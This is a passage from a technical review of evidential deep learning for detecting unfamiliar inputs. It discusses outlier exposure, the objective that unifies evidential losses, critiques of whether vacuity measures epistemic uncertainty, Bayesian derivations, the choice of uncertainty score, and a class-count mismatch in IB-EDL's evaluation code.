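DAL was slightly better on ImageNet-200 but clearly worse on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. All of these comparisons use softmax classifiers. The closest evidence for evidential classifiers is that Nandy and colleagues' Prior Network benefited from learning a hundred known classes, which suggests that variety in the known data can partly compensate for a narrow auxiliary set.

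### Known classes in the auxiliary data

A large auxiliary set will probably include some of the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the web collection, but other photographs of cats and trucks remained, and training treats these as unknown. As with Prior Networks, the harm is greatest when the overlap is concentrated in one class. With ten equally common classes and λ = 0.5, the ideal probability of the correct class for a clear known image falls from 1 to 0.96 if a tenth of the auxiliary images show known classes in their usual proportions. If that tenth consists entirely of trucks, the ideal probability for a typical truck falls to 0.70.

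The strong results of outlier exposure suggest that light contamination of a varied collection is tolerable, although Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare it with a fully cleaned one. For evidential networks, the only argument comes from the density-ratio formula. Wan and colleagues avoided contamination for CIFAR by using 597 classes from the TinyImageNet project that do not overlap with the known classes or the test sets.

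Training outliers and test unknowns can still come from the same source after shared categories are removed. The outliers used to train the CIFAR classifiers are the same kind of image as those in TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, even though the categories differ. This may partly explain why outlier exposure raised the CIFAR-100 classifier's near-OOD AUROC by 0.080 but its far-OOD AUROC by only 0.037.

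### Costs for known inputs

Training with unknown samples usually has little effect on average accuracy. In Wan and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training with the 300,000 web images lowered it from 95.5% to 94.2%, while training with YFCC-15M left it unchanged. An auxiliary set close to the known data may help the model detect more unknowns but also lower its accuracy more, as the density ratio would predict.

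Whether training with unknown samples increases an evidential network's classification error depends on the loss function. On SVHN, Malinin and Gales measured an error rate of 4.3% for a plain network, 5.7% for a Prior Network trained with forward KL divergence, and 4.2% for one trained with reverse KL divergence. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the reverse-KL network had an error rate of 40.3%, slightly below the plain network's 41.7%.

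Training with unknown samples can make a network reject typical images of rare classes, and average accuracy can hide this. Suppose that typical images of a common class are nine times as frequent in the known data as similar images are in the auxiliary data, so w is 0.9. For a class with a tenth as many examples and the same number of similar auxiliary images, w is 0.47. A ten-class Prior Network with β = 100 would give the two classes vacuities of 0.10 and 0.17. In m-EDL, where the vacuity is the probability of an unknown class, they would be 0.10 and 0.53, so the network would reject typical images of the rare class. This result comes from the formulas, not an experiment, but it is easy to check by counting false alarms for each class on held-out data. Giving rare classes more weight in the known loss would counteract the effect.

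For imbalanced data, Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest training the classifier to predict the class frequencies for outliers instead of equal probabilities, though they did not need this for their own datasets. An evidential classifier can do the same by using the class frequencies as its base rates, so that it predicts these frequencies when an input has no evidence. This makes the prediction more sensible but does not restore the rare class's evidence.

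Known objects in unusual conditions are another difficult case. Wang and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the system accepted an image and labelled it correctly, or rejected an image it would have mislabelled. Using the maximum softmax probability, they found that the share of correct decisions, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.661 for ordinary training and 0.623 for outlier exposure with YFCC-15M. They did not report this score for Places, which had been the better auxiliary set for detecting new classes.

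The weight of the auxiliary loss, γ, also affects how many known inputs a system rejects. Take the earlier one-dimensional example, with known inputs centred at 0, auxiliary samples centred at 2, ten classes and β = 100. If the system rejects everything with a vacuity above 0.5, an ideal Prior Network gives these results:

| γ | Known inputs rejected | Auxiliary-type inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
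| 0.1 | 0.06% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 46% |
| 10 | 17% | 85% |

A threshold based on held-out known data removes this dependence. If the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, the system rejects 64% of the auxiliary-type inputs for every γ, because γ doesn't change the ideal ranking. Real networks have limited capacity, so a larger γ can also change the features they learn. Wan and colleagues call the corresponding weight the most influential factor in their softmax method. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their weight, λ, with separate validation outliers, which avoids tuning on the test sets but requires another sample of unknowns.

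### Whether uniform labels are the wrong target

Wan and colleagues argue that outlier exposure trains networks towards the wrong output. In their example, the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and an auxiliary image shows a school bus. A uniform label gives all three classes equal probability, although the bus looks more like a truck than a cat or a dog. They call the resulting loss of information over-softening and argue that it makes known and unknown inputs harder to separate.

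Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE) replaces the uniform label with a softened version of the network's own prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T and applies softmax. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are 4, 1 and 0, the prediction is (0.94, 0.05, 0.02). With T = 4, the target becomes (0.54, 0.26, 0.20), which is much less confident but keeps the classes in the same order. The network learns T during training, between limits of 1 and 10. One loss term pulls the softened target towards uniform, and another pulls the prediction towards the softened target.

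Wan and colleagues prove that a finite temperature shrinks the gap between the top two logits less than a uniform label does. The proof is sound, but it does not show that a larger gap helps detection. To argue that, they use an upper bound on the difference in average confidence between known and unknown inputs, which they interpret as a warning against shrinking the gap too far. The bound does not support this interpretation. A uniform output gives the lowest possible maximum probability, 1/K, so if every outlier had a uniform output and known images kept their confidence, the separation would be as large as possible. Uniform labels can therefore do harm only indirectly, by damaging the features that the network needs for known classes or for new kinds of unknown.

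The formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues also suggests that training with uniform labels need not erase all resemblance to known classes. If an image like the bus has w = 0.3, and a known image at that point would be a truck with probability 0.9, the best output still gives "truck" a probability of 0.50. Each auxiliary image has a uniform label, but the best output averages the labels of similar known and auxiliary images.

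The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The table gives AUROC values for the version of AOE that learns the temperature and the network's weights together.

| Known data | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Near-OOD, AOE | Far-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.882 | 0.892 |

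AOE also recovered the lost accuracy on ImageNet-200, reaching 86.5% compared with 85.8% for outlier exposure and 86.4% for ordinary training. But its better label only reduced the harm from the auxiliary data, as its far-OOD AUROC there was still below the 0.901 of a network trained without those images. T2FNorm, which changes only how the network trains on known classes, reached 0.934.

All of these experiments use softmax classifiers, which can indicate that an input is unfamiliar only by making the class probabilities more equal. An evidential classifier can lower the total evidence and still indicate which known class the input most resembles. With evidence of 0.3 for "truck" and none for "cat" or "dog", the vacuity is 0.91, but "truck" is still the most probable class, at 0.39. The target that Malinin and Gales chose for adversarial images works this way. Using such a target for ordinary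 unknown samples would require deciding which known class each sample resembles, and AOE's softened predictions are one possible source of that information.

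## What the learned uncertainty means

The two strategies seem to learn vacuity in different ways, but many of their losses are versions of one objective. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, write it as a divergence between the network's output and a target Dirichlet distribution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\,\mathrm{Div}\!\left[D(\alpha_0 + \nu \mathbf{y}),\,D(\alpha)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\,\mathrm{Div}\!\left[D(\alpha_0),\,D(\alpha)\right]$$

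Div is the KL divergence, taken in either direction. The vector $\alpha_0$ holds the concentration parameters for an input with no evidence. These are normally all ones, which makes $D(\alpha_0)$ the flat distribution. The vector $\mathbf{y}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and ν is the amount of evidence the target assigns to the true class (the β of Prior Networks). The known-class strategy sets γ to zero, while the unknown-sample strategy uses both terms.

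Known-class losses usually add an error, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, to λ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution. Shen and colleagues prove that when the error is cross-entropy, minimising this sum is equivalent to minimising the first term above with reverse KL and ν = 1/λ. A penalty weight of λ = 0.01 therefore sets a target of 100 for the evidence.

### Which losses the objective covers

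| Loss | Order of the KL divergence | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, 2018 | Forward | Above 0 |
| Prior Network, 2019 | Reverse | Above 0 |
| Averaged cross-entropy with a KL penalty, as in Posterior Networks | Reverse | 0 |
| Averaged squared error with a KL penalty on all the evidence | Reverse | 0 |

The last row differs slightly from the original evidential loss, which leaves the evidence for the true class out of its penalty. Fisher-information EDL is also an exception, because the proof requires fixed weights in the squared error and this method's weights change with the network's output.

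The result doesn't cover Bao and colleagues' Evidential Uncertainty Calibration, which has no fixed target distribution because the direction in which it pushes uncertainty depends on whether the current prediction is right. Their action-recognition system also has no KL penalty, so for a training video that it classifies correctly, both the classification loss and the calibration term fall as evidence grows. The ideal vacuity for such a video is zero, even if the training set contains only a handful of similar ones. The criticisms below therefore broadly apply to this system, although the theorems do not. The result also doesn't cover losses that reward high vacuity on unknown samples.

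### The best possible output

For reverse KL and a flat $\alpha_0$, Shen and colleagues prove that the network's best output for a known input x is

$$\alpha(x) = \alpha_0 + \nu\,\eta(x)$$

where η(x) is the vector of true class probabilities. This is the output that Carlotti and colleagues also derived for known-class training: a fixed amount of evidence, ν, divided among the classes in proportion to their true probabilities. It follows because the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, so averaging the log-densities of the targets for single labels averages their parameters.

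With K = 10 and ν = 100, S is 110 and the vacuity is 0.09 for every known input, however many training examples there are. If the evidence were a real count of examples, starting from the flat distribution, the vacuity would be 0.67 after 5 examples of an input and 0.002 after 5,000.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and training that reaches the minimum, but the vacuity can be constant without unlimited data. Carlotti and colleagues prove that a network that fits a finite training set perfectly gives each training example evidence of exactly ν for its observed label. The vacuity at those points is again K/(K + ν), regardless of how many there are.

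When training includes unknown samples, the total evidence becomes νw, where w is the probability that an input is known rather than auxiliary. This matches the density-ratio formula for Prior Networks. Doubling both training sets leaves w unchanged, so vacuity still does not depend on the amount of data.

With squared error and the penalty on all the evidence, the target is instead a normal distribution centred on the true probabilities and truncated at the edges of the triangle, with a width that depends only on λ. The network has to approximate this with a Dirichlet distribution. For two classes and λ = 0.01, the best approximation has S of about 99 when the classes are equally likely and about 63 when the split is 80 to 20. The network therefore assigns more evidence to the more ambiguous input, and the size of the training set still has no effect.

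### Uncertainty that does not shrink with data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the model sees more examples and vanish with unlimited data. Shen and colleagues conclude that the quantity in the theorem is not epistemic uncertainty. They checked this by training evidential networks on datasets of increasing size. Accuracy on held-out images rose, but the average mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant.

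They make a similar complaint about aleatoric uncertainty, which should depend only on the noise in the data. The table applies the standard formulas to the ideal output of a ten-class network for a known input with an unambiguous label. With unlimited data, the last three columns should all be zero.

| ν | S | Vacuity | Aleatoric uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
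| 100 | 110 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

At ν = 10, the network predicts substantial noise in data that has none. The researcher could make the values in all three columns as small as desired by raising ν, without collecting any new examples.

### Learning uncertainty from labels

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argued that we should not expect a model to learn epistemic uncertainty from a loss on labels. Estimating a Dirichlet distribution in the usual way requires a sample of probability vectors drawn from it, but such a sample cannot exist because each input has only one true probability vector. The distribution represents the model's uncertainty about that vector, and the data contains no correct value for that uncertainty.

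Their main example is a coin with an unknown bias. They require the learner's expected uncertainty never to rise as tosses accumulate, and to fall at some point. With unlimited tosses, the learned distribution should also shrink to a single point at the true bias.

Without a KL penalty, both squared error and cross-entropy fail to capture uncertainty about the class probabilities. Spreading the distribution around its mean raises the average error, so the best output is always a single point. After ten coin tosses with six heads, for example, the learned distribution puts all its weight on a 0.6 probability of heads.

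A KL penalty prevents this, but the evidential loss then applies the prior again at every training example instead of once for the whole dataset. The prior's influence therefore never fades as data accumulates, the way it does in Bayesian inference. Suppose half the tosses come up heads. With cross-entropy and λ = 0.01, the best output is (51, 51) after 10 tosses and still (51, 51) after 1,000. The Bayesian answers are (6, 6) and (501, 501), so the same λ makes the learner far too certain after 10 tosses and far too uncertain after 1,000.

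Setting λ to one divided by the number of tosses would give exactly the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues consider a λ that shrinks as the sample grows, but object that someone outside the learner would then control its uncertainty. Classifiers also present a practical problem, because a single λ based on the total number of images would give common and rare kinds of image the same evidence.

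Their simulation does not illustrate the problem well. With squared error and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the best output for a fair coin fell from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, compared with 9.97 for the flat distribution. An ordinary Bayesian posterior behaves the same way. If the penalty is applied once for the whole dataset, the entropy after 1,000 tosses should be 4.87, which is the value they report. If it is applied once per toss, as in the formula they analyse, the entropy should stay close to 9.7. They therefore appear to have used a different loss in the simulation than in the theory.

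Shen and colleagues also found an error in the proofs of two of the 2022 paper's three theorems. These two theorems concern the penalty, one for values of λ that are too large and the other for values that are too small. Both proofs take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, but it is minus infinity. With any positive λ, the penalty on a single-point output is therefore infinite, so the theorem about small values, which relies on such outputs, fails.

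The loss still fails after the correction. Shen and colleagues' theorem implies that the distribution never shrinks to a point for any positive λ, which is a stronger result than the one about large values. The loss also violates the requirement that uncertainty never rise, though for a reason the faulty proof did not give. With cross-entropy and λ = 0.01, a single toss gives (101, 1) or (1, 101), while many tosses of a fair coin give values close to (51, 51), which has higher entropy. More data therefore makes the learner less certain as measured by entropy and leaves its vacuity unchanged.

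*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers the more favourable case in which a true distribution over probability vectors exists. A proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy for ordinary class probabilities, is a loss that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true distribution. The paper extends this definition to distributions over probabilities and argues that there is virtually no proper scoring rule for them.

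For example, one bag might contain only fair coins, while in another bag half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. If someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once and puts it back, the two bags produce heads equally often. With a loss computed only from these single tosses, any given forecast has the same average loss for both bags, so a forecaster can't score better by describing the right one.

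Shen and colleagues reply that the result applies only to losses that compare the output with individual labels in this way. A KL divergence can instead compare the output directly with a target distribution, if a researcher can construct a suitable one. This reply is correct, but the difficulty is then finding that target.

### A reference distribution

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose a reference distribution that an evidential network should ideally output. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary classifier on each. For a given input, the classifiers' predictions form the reference distribution, which shows how much the answer depends on which examples happened to be in the training set.

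They tested the idea on a problem with two classes and a single input x. The probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and all training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5. They drew 100 training sets to estimate the reference, then trained evidential networks with the same two hidden layers on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

Averaging cross-entropy over the output distribution, with no penalty, produced an extremely narrow distribution. Adding a penalty widened it, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially above 0.5, where there was no training data. Changing λ between 0 and 0.5 did not bring it close to the reference. Without a penalty, the concentration parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs of training.

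They also tested a loss that depends only on the expected probability. Many Dirichlet distributions have the same expected probability, so this loss is the same for all of them. Forty networks trained on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights ended with very different concentration parameters. Adding a penalty made the runs more consistent, but only because it favored the flattest of the distributions with the same loss.

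Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget. For a given λ, the total uncertainty over the training examples has a fixed limit, and training can only change how it is distributed among them. They prove that for any data source there is some λ and some input for which the output differs from the reference. This result is weak on its own, because almost any method fails with a badly chosen setting, but it is stronger when combined with the fixed target. A well-chosen λ might match the width of the reference for one input at one sample size, but the reference normally narrows as the training set grows and the evidential target does not.

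Jürgens and colleagues don't call the reference distribution the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. It can also be narrow for unfamiliar inputs. If every resampled network extrapolates in the same way beyond the training data, their predictions will match there and may all be wrong.

### Total concentration as energy

If the total concentration $S$ is not epistemic uncertainty, its success in OOD detection needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues explain it through energy-based detectors, which compute a free energy for each input and treat inputs with high values as unfamiliar. For a classifier with logits $z_k$, the free energy is $-\ln \sum_k \exp(z_k)$. In an evidential network with $\alpha_k = \exp(z_k)$, this equals $-\ln S$.

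A detector of this kind from 2020 trains with ordinary cross-entropy plus

$$\tau\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[\max(0,\,E - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}} - E)^2\right]\right\}$$

where E is the free energy and τ sets the weight. The first part pushes the energy of known inputs below the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second pushes the energy of auxiliary inputs above the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. Setting $m_{\text{in}}$ to −ln ν and $m_{\text{out}}$ to −ln K gives nearly the same goals as a Prior Network. With ten classes and ν = 100, the margins are −4.6 and −2.3, which correspond to S of 100 and 10. The evidential targets are 110 and 10. The main difference is that the energy loss is satisfied once an input is on the right side of its margin, while reverse KL has an exact target.

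In this reading, ν and K are the two ends of a scale, not numbers of observations. Shen and colleagues found that smaller values of λ consistently improved OOD detection on CIFAR-10, and their default of 0.0001 sets a target of 10,000 for the evidence on every known image. That is about twice the number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class, so the target makes sense as a wide gap between two margins but not as a count of similar images.

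They tested this interpretation by replacing reverse KL with the squared difference between the logarithms of α and its target. The networks behaved much as before, both on two-dimensional clusters of points and on images. In the two-dimensional test, a network trained only on known classes, without a density model or unknown samples, could not separate the known region from the rest with either loss. Only the first half of the energy objective applies to such a network, so it isn't trained to raise the energy outside the known region.

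The two losses differ more for ambiguous inputs. For an image equally likely to belong to either of two classes, the squared difference is smallest at about 10 for each class, compared with 51 for the original loss. With ten classes, the vacuity is 0.36 instead of 0.09. The substitute therefore treats ambiguity partly as unfamiliarity, which the original loss avoids. This difference would hardly show in image collections with mostly clear labels.

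### Ranking without a meaningful scale

The simplest defence of evidential learning is that detection needs only a ranking. If unfamiliar inputs get higher vacuity than familiar ones, it doesn't matter whether the values for the familiar ones are correct. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and think it probably explains the good results reported for evidential methods. They also hypothesize that the scores may act as density estimates in feature space.

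This defence is stronger for the unknown-sample strategy because its ideal vacuity depends only on w, which gives it a clear meaning as a comparison between known and auxiliary inputs. With known-class training, a good ranking depends on how the network generalises, as it would with softmax.

A ranking is also of little use for some other uses of epistemic uncertainty. To decide which new examples to label, for instance, one wants to know which known inputs the model has seen too rarely, but an ideal known-class network gives all known inputs the same vacuity. In real networks vacuity varies, because they never reach the ideal. This variation may be informative, but the loss gives no reason to trust it.

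### Distilling disagreement

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to using a single set of network parameters. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the range of models that the data would allow, and a single network has no information about the others. They propose training many ordinary classifiers, then teaching one evidential network to reproduce the classifiers' disagreement, which is known as distillation.

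The classifiers can differ in their random starting weights, as in an ensemble, or in the units that dropout switches off. Shen and colleagues propose a bootstrap version, in which each of 100 classifiers trains on a different random 80% of the data. The evidential network then minimises

$$-\sum_i \sum_j \ln D\!\left(p_j(x_i) \mid \alpha(x_i)\right)$$

where $p_j(x_i)$ is classifier j's probability vector for training input i. If the vectors lie close together, the best-fitting Dirichlet distribution is sharp. If they are scattered, it is flat. After training, a prediction needs only the one network, so almost all the extra cost comes beforehand.

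Distillation addresses the objection about data. More data should make the classifiers agree on known inputs, and in Shen and colleagues' experiments the distilled uncertainty fell towards zero as the training set grew. Distillation also avoids the negative result about scoring rules because its targets are whole probability vectors rather than single labels.

The scale of the uncertainty can still be wrong. For a simple average, estimates from random 80% subsets of one dataset have about half the standard deviation of estimates from new datasets, because the subsets share most of their examples. A Dirichlet distribution fitted to this narrower spread would have about four times as much total concentration as it should. In neural networks, random starting weights add some disagreement, so the actual error could be smaller or larger, but the method doesn't reproduce the reference distribution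 exactly.

Distillation does not directly control uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs either. The sum above includes only training inputs, so the evidential network is never trained on how much the classifiers disagree about other inputs. It may learn which features accompany disagreement and apply this to unfamiliar inputs, but that again depends on generalisation. Adding unlabelled auxiliary inputs to the sum would combine distillation with the unknown-sample strategy.

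Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, replace the evidential network with an ensemble. They run the ensemble on each new input and choose the Dirichlet distribution that matches the mean and variance of its predictions. For a class with mean probability m and variance v, S = m(1 − m)/v − 1. If the predictions average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, S is 15, and with a standard deviation of 0.02 it is 399. The classifiers' disagreement on the new input determines S, so there is no λ to choose and no need to generalise from training inputs. However, every prediction requires running the whole ensemble, which loses the single pass that was one of the main attractions of evidential learning.

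### Bayesian derivations

Three papers from 2026 derive evidential learning from Bayesian statistics. They start from similar mathematics but draw different conclusions from it.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, treat the class probabilities as unobserved, with a Dirichlet prior, and the evidence as observations of each class. Bayes' rule then gives α = e + 1 for a flat prior. The derivation also gives a KL penalty on the evidence for all classes, including the true one, which answers the objection that the original loss sets no upper limit on evidence for clearly labelled images.

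They also add a structural limit by making the evidence for a class depend on the cosine similarity between the input's features and a learned prototype, which measures only the direction of the features. An input far from the training data can no longer gain evidence just by having larger features, which was one way known-class networks became confident on such inputs. It can still gain evidence if its features point in the same direction as a prototype.

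The derivation does not make the uncertainty depend on the amount of data. Tang and colleagues' loss combines squared error with a full KL penalty, as in the last row of the earlier table, so its target is also fixed. They also prove that adding 1 to the evidence minimises an upper bound on the error for new inputs. But they consider only values of 1 or more, so the proof does not cover the value of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues found worked better.

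Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, show that the KL weight corresponds to counting each label ν times in a Bayesian update. They interpret vacuity as distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between test and training data, and not as uncertainty about the network's parameters. In support, they show that the mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2S) when S is large, so it shrinks along with vacuity. The approximation is rough for confident outputs, giving 0.041 instead of 0.035 for the example with ν = 100.

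This answers the objection about terminology. Liu and colleagues concede that vacuity does not vanish, which is less surprising if it was never meant to include uncertainty about parameters. But the shared formula shows only that vacuity and mutual information measure the same property of a Dirichlet distribution, not that training makes this property track the mismatch between test and training data.

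Carlotti and colleagues prove a similar equivalence and treat it as a criticism. In the Bayesian model behind the evidential loss, every training example has its own class probabilities, unrelated to those of any other example. Exact inference in this model would therefore predict the prior for every new input. Evidential classifiers make useful predictions only because a single network has to approximate all the separate posteriors, which forces similar inputs to share information. The model does not specify how far that sharing should extend, so it cannot justify the evidence that the network assigns away from its training data.

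Their density-informed pseudo-counts replace the constant ν with n p(x), the training-set size times the density at x, so evidence grows with the data. They prove that if the density model and the classifier both converge to the truth, the output concentrates on the true class probabilities at any input from the known distribution. This is the only one of the three Bayesian proposals that meets the requirement that uncertainty vanish as the training data grows.

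However, the growth with n doesn't affect detection. Multiplying every input's evidence by the same factor doesn't change how the inputs rank, and Carlotti and colleagues found the same AUROC with and without the factor. It did change the predicted probabilities, which were close to uniform on CIFAR-10 without it. The formula also counts nearby examples regardless of what the classifier learned from them, so vacuity will be low in a region with plenty of training data even if the classifier is wrong there.

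## How the two strategies compare in tests

Published tests give conflicting results on whether training with unknown samples improves detection. Malinin and Gales reported large gains from it in 2018. In the most direct comparison of the two strategies, Shen and colleagues found that it made detection much worse on CIFAR-10 and made no difference on average on CIFAR-100. The results differ because of how each group trained its networks, which images it tested them on and how it scored the outputs.

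### What a fair comparison holds fixed

For a fair comparison, both strategies should use the same known data and backbone, and the trained classifiers should be about equally accurate. A network with poor features for the known classes usually recognises unfamiliar inputs poorly too, whatever its loss. Ray compared twelve methods on CIFAR-10, all built on ResNet-18. The evidential network had an average AUROC of 0.858 over three unfamiliar datasets, slightly below the softmax network's 0.867. But it labelled only 82% of the known images correctly, compared with 87% for the softmax network and 95% for an ensemble of five. Its lower AUROC may therefore come from poor training rather than from using vacuity as the score.

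The unfamiliar test inputs should be absent from training and preferably come from a different collection than the auxiliary samples, since overlap between the two collections tends to improve detection. Researchers also need to choose every setting without looking at the unfamiliar test inputs. This is harder with the unknown-sample strategy because it involves more choices, including the auxiliary dataset and its weight γ.

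Finally, researchers should choose the uncertainty score before testing. If they compute several scores and keep the best one for each test, they are tuning on the unknown samples in the test set.

### Choosing the score

The usual scores are vacuity, mutual information, differential entropy and the maximum expected probability. Differential entropy, which is highest for a flat distribution, has the formula

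$$\ln B(\alpha) + (S - K)\,\psi(S) - \sum_k (\alpha_k - 1)\,\psi(\alpha_k)$$

The scores can rank two inputs differently by familiarity, as three outputs of a three-class network show. A low maximum probability means more uncertainty, while a high value means more uncertainty for the other scores.

| α | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
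| (20, 20, 20) | 0.05 | 0.016 | −2.9 | 0.33 |
| (30, 1, 1) | 0.09 | 0.026 | −4.9 | 0.94 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.140 | −1.6 | 0.67 |

Vacuity and mutual information rank (4, 1, 1) as the least familiar and (20, 20, 20) as the most familiar. Maximum probability ranks (20, 20, 20) as the most uncertain, because the evidence favours no class. Differential entropy also ranks (4, 1, 1) as the least familiar, but it rises when the density moves from a corner of the triangle to the middle, so it ranks (20, 20, 20) as less familiar than (30, 1, 1).

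The choice of uncertainty measure makes little difference on clean photographs. For the 2018 Prior Network trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC on images of house numbers was 0.981 with maximum probability, 0.982 with mutual information and 0.985 with differential entropy. Malinin and Gales attribute the similar scores to the small number of ambiguous images in the known classes.

The choice of score matters much more when known inputs are ambiguous, as in the test with noisy digits. In that test, the Prior Network's entropy and mutual information both failed, while its differential entropy still reached 0.998. Mutual information can still be a useful score, since it reached 0.791 for Monte Carlo dropout on the same digits. It probably failed for the Prior Network because of the forward KL loss.

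Differential entropy was the worst of the four scores Malinin and Gales tried for detecting the Prior Network's errors. On CIFAR-10, its AUPR for errors was 0.455, compared with 0.527 for maximum probability. Nandy and colleagues found that it also fails for networks that learn to output parameters far below 1 for unknown inputs.

The most extreme example is the Natural Posterior Network, which bases its evidence on a density estimate. In Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, its average AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets was 0.20 when scored by mutual information and 0.63 when scored by differential entropy. Reversing the mutual information score would give 0.80, but someone with data only from the known classes would have no reason to reverse it.

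A score therefore has to suit the outputs that the loss produces. Vacuity is a reasonable default for networks with α = e + 1, where a low total always means little evidence. If α can fall below 1, it is worth first checking how the score treats ambiguous known inputs. This check needs only known data. If held-out images with two plausible labels get the highest uncertainty, the score is measuring ambiguity.

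### Scoring with different numbers of classes

Vacuity is K/S, so it is also misleading if a test uses a different number of classes, K, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This can happen when a language model answers multiple-choice questions, because its classes are the answer letters, and the number of letters can differ between datasets. An ordinary image classifier avoids this problem, because a network trained on CIFAR-10 has ten outputs whatever image it receives.

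McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model, with the original evidential loss on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions. The unfamiliar questions came from ARC-Challenge, another science question set. With four classes for both sets, AUROC was 0.581. With the model's answers unchanged, counting a fifth, empty class for only the unfamiliar questions raised AUROC to 0.851, and counting eight classes raised it to 0.926.

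For example, if S is 20 for a familiar question and 22 for an unfamiliar one, the model has slightly more evidence for the unfamiliar one.

| Classes counted | Vacuity, familiar | Vacuity, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for both | 0.200 | 0.182 |
| 4 for familiar, 5 for unfamiliar | 0.200 | 0.217 |
| 5 for both | 0.238 | 0.217 |

An empty class has α = 1, so it adds one to both K and S. Adding it only to the unfamiliar question makes that question look less familiar than the other. Adding it to both restores the original order. In general, adding m empty classes to every input turns a vacuity of u into

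$$u' = \frac{(K+m)\,u}{K + m\,u}$$

which always rises with u. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at exactly 0.581 however many empty classes one adds to both sets.

McNamara found this mismatch in the released code of IB-EDL, a version of evidential learning for language models that limits how much information reaches the evidence. The code scored ARC questions with five classes, although 99.5% of them have four options. The setting seems to have come from an earlier project and spread to at least two others. The table gives the AUROC of vacuity with that code, before and after matching the number of classes.

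| Unfamiliar questions | EDL, mismatched | EDL, matched | IB-EDL, mismatched | IB-EDL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU Math | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

After correction, both methods are only a little better than chance on the first three sets, which resemble the training questions. Vacuity still works well on the mathematics questions, which are a far-OOD test. The original IB-EDL evaluation scored mathematics correctly, with four classes, and the mismatched figures in that row come from a deliberate test of the effect. For CommonsenseQA, which has five options, matching also removed the questions whose answer was E, so part of the change may come from the different set of questions.

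The figures do not fully support McNamara's claim that a mismatch that applies equally to every method does not affect comparisons between them. On CommonsenseQA, IB-EDL was ahead by 0.068 before the correction and behind by 0.053 after it. In McNamara's implementation, the order stayed the same, but IB-EDL's lead on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.117 to 0.050. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the matched results for IB-EDL differed by as much as 0.142 between the two implementations, so small differences between the methods mean little.

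The weak near-OOD results may also be less of a failure than they look, because ARC's science questions each have a correct answer among their four options, and a user would normally want the model to answer them.

### Prior Networks and belief matching

Shen and colleagues made the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of training with unknown samples. The methods they compared included belief matching, which trains only on known classes, and a Prior Network with reverse KL. Belief matching's loss is equivalent to the Prior Network's without the term for auxiliary samples, so the two differ mainly in whether they use unknown samples.

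They built all the methods for a given dataset on the same base network, resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels and averaged over five runs. The Prior Network used CIFAR-100 as auxiliary data when CIFAR-10 was the known dataset, and TinyImageNet when CIFAR-100 was. The unfamiliar test images were house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), TinyImageNet photographs and corrupted versions of the known test images, with blurring, shuffled pixels or altered contrast. The tables give AUROC with mutual information as the score, first for CIFAR-10:

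| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, with unknown samples | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 |
| Belief matching | 0.975 | 0.936 | 0.874 | 0.988 |
| Original EDL | 0.962 | 0.903 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
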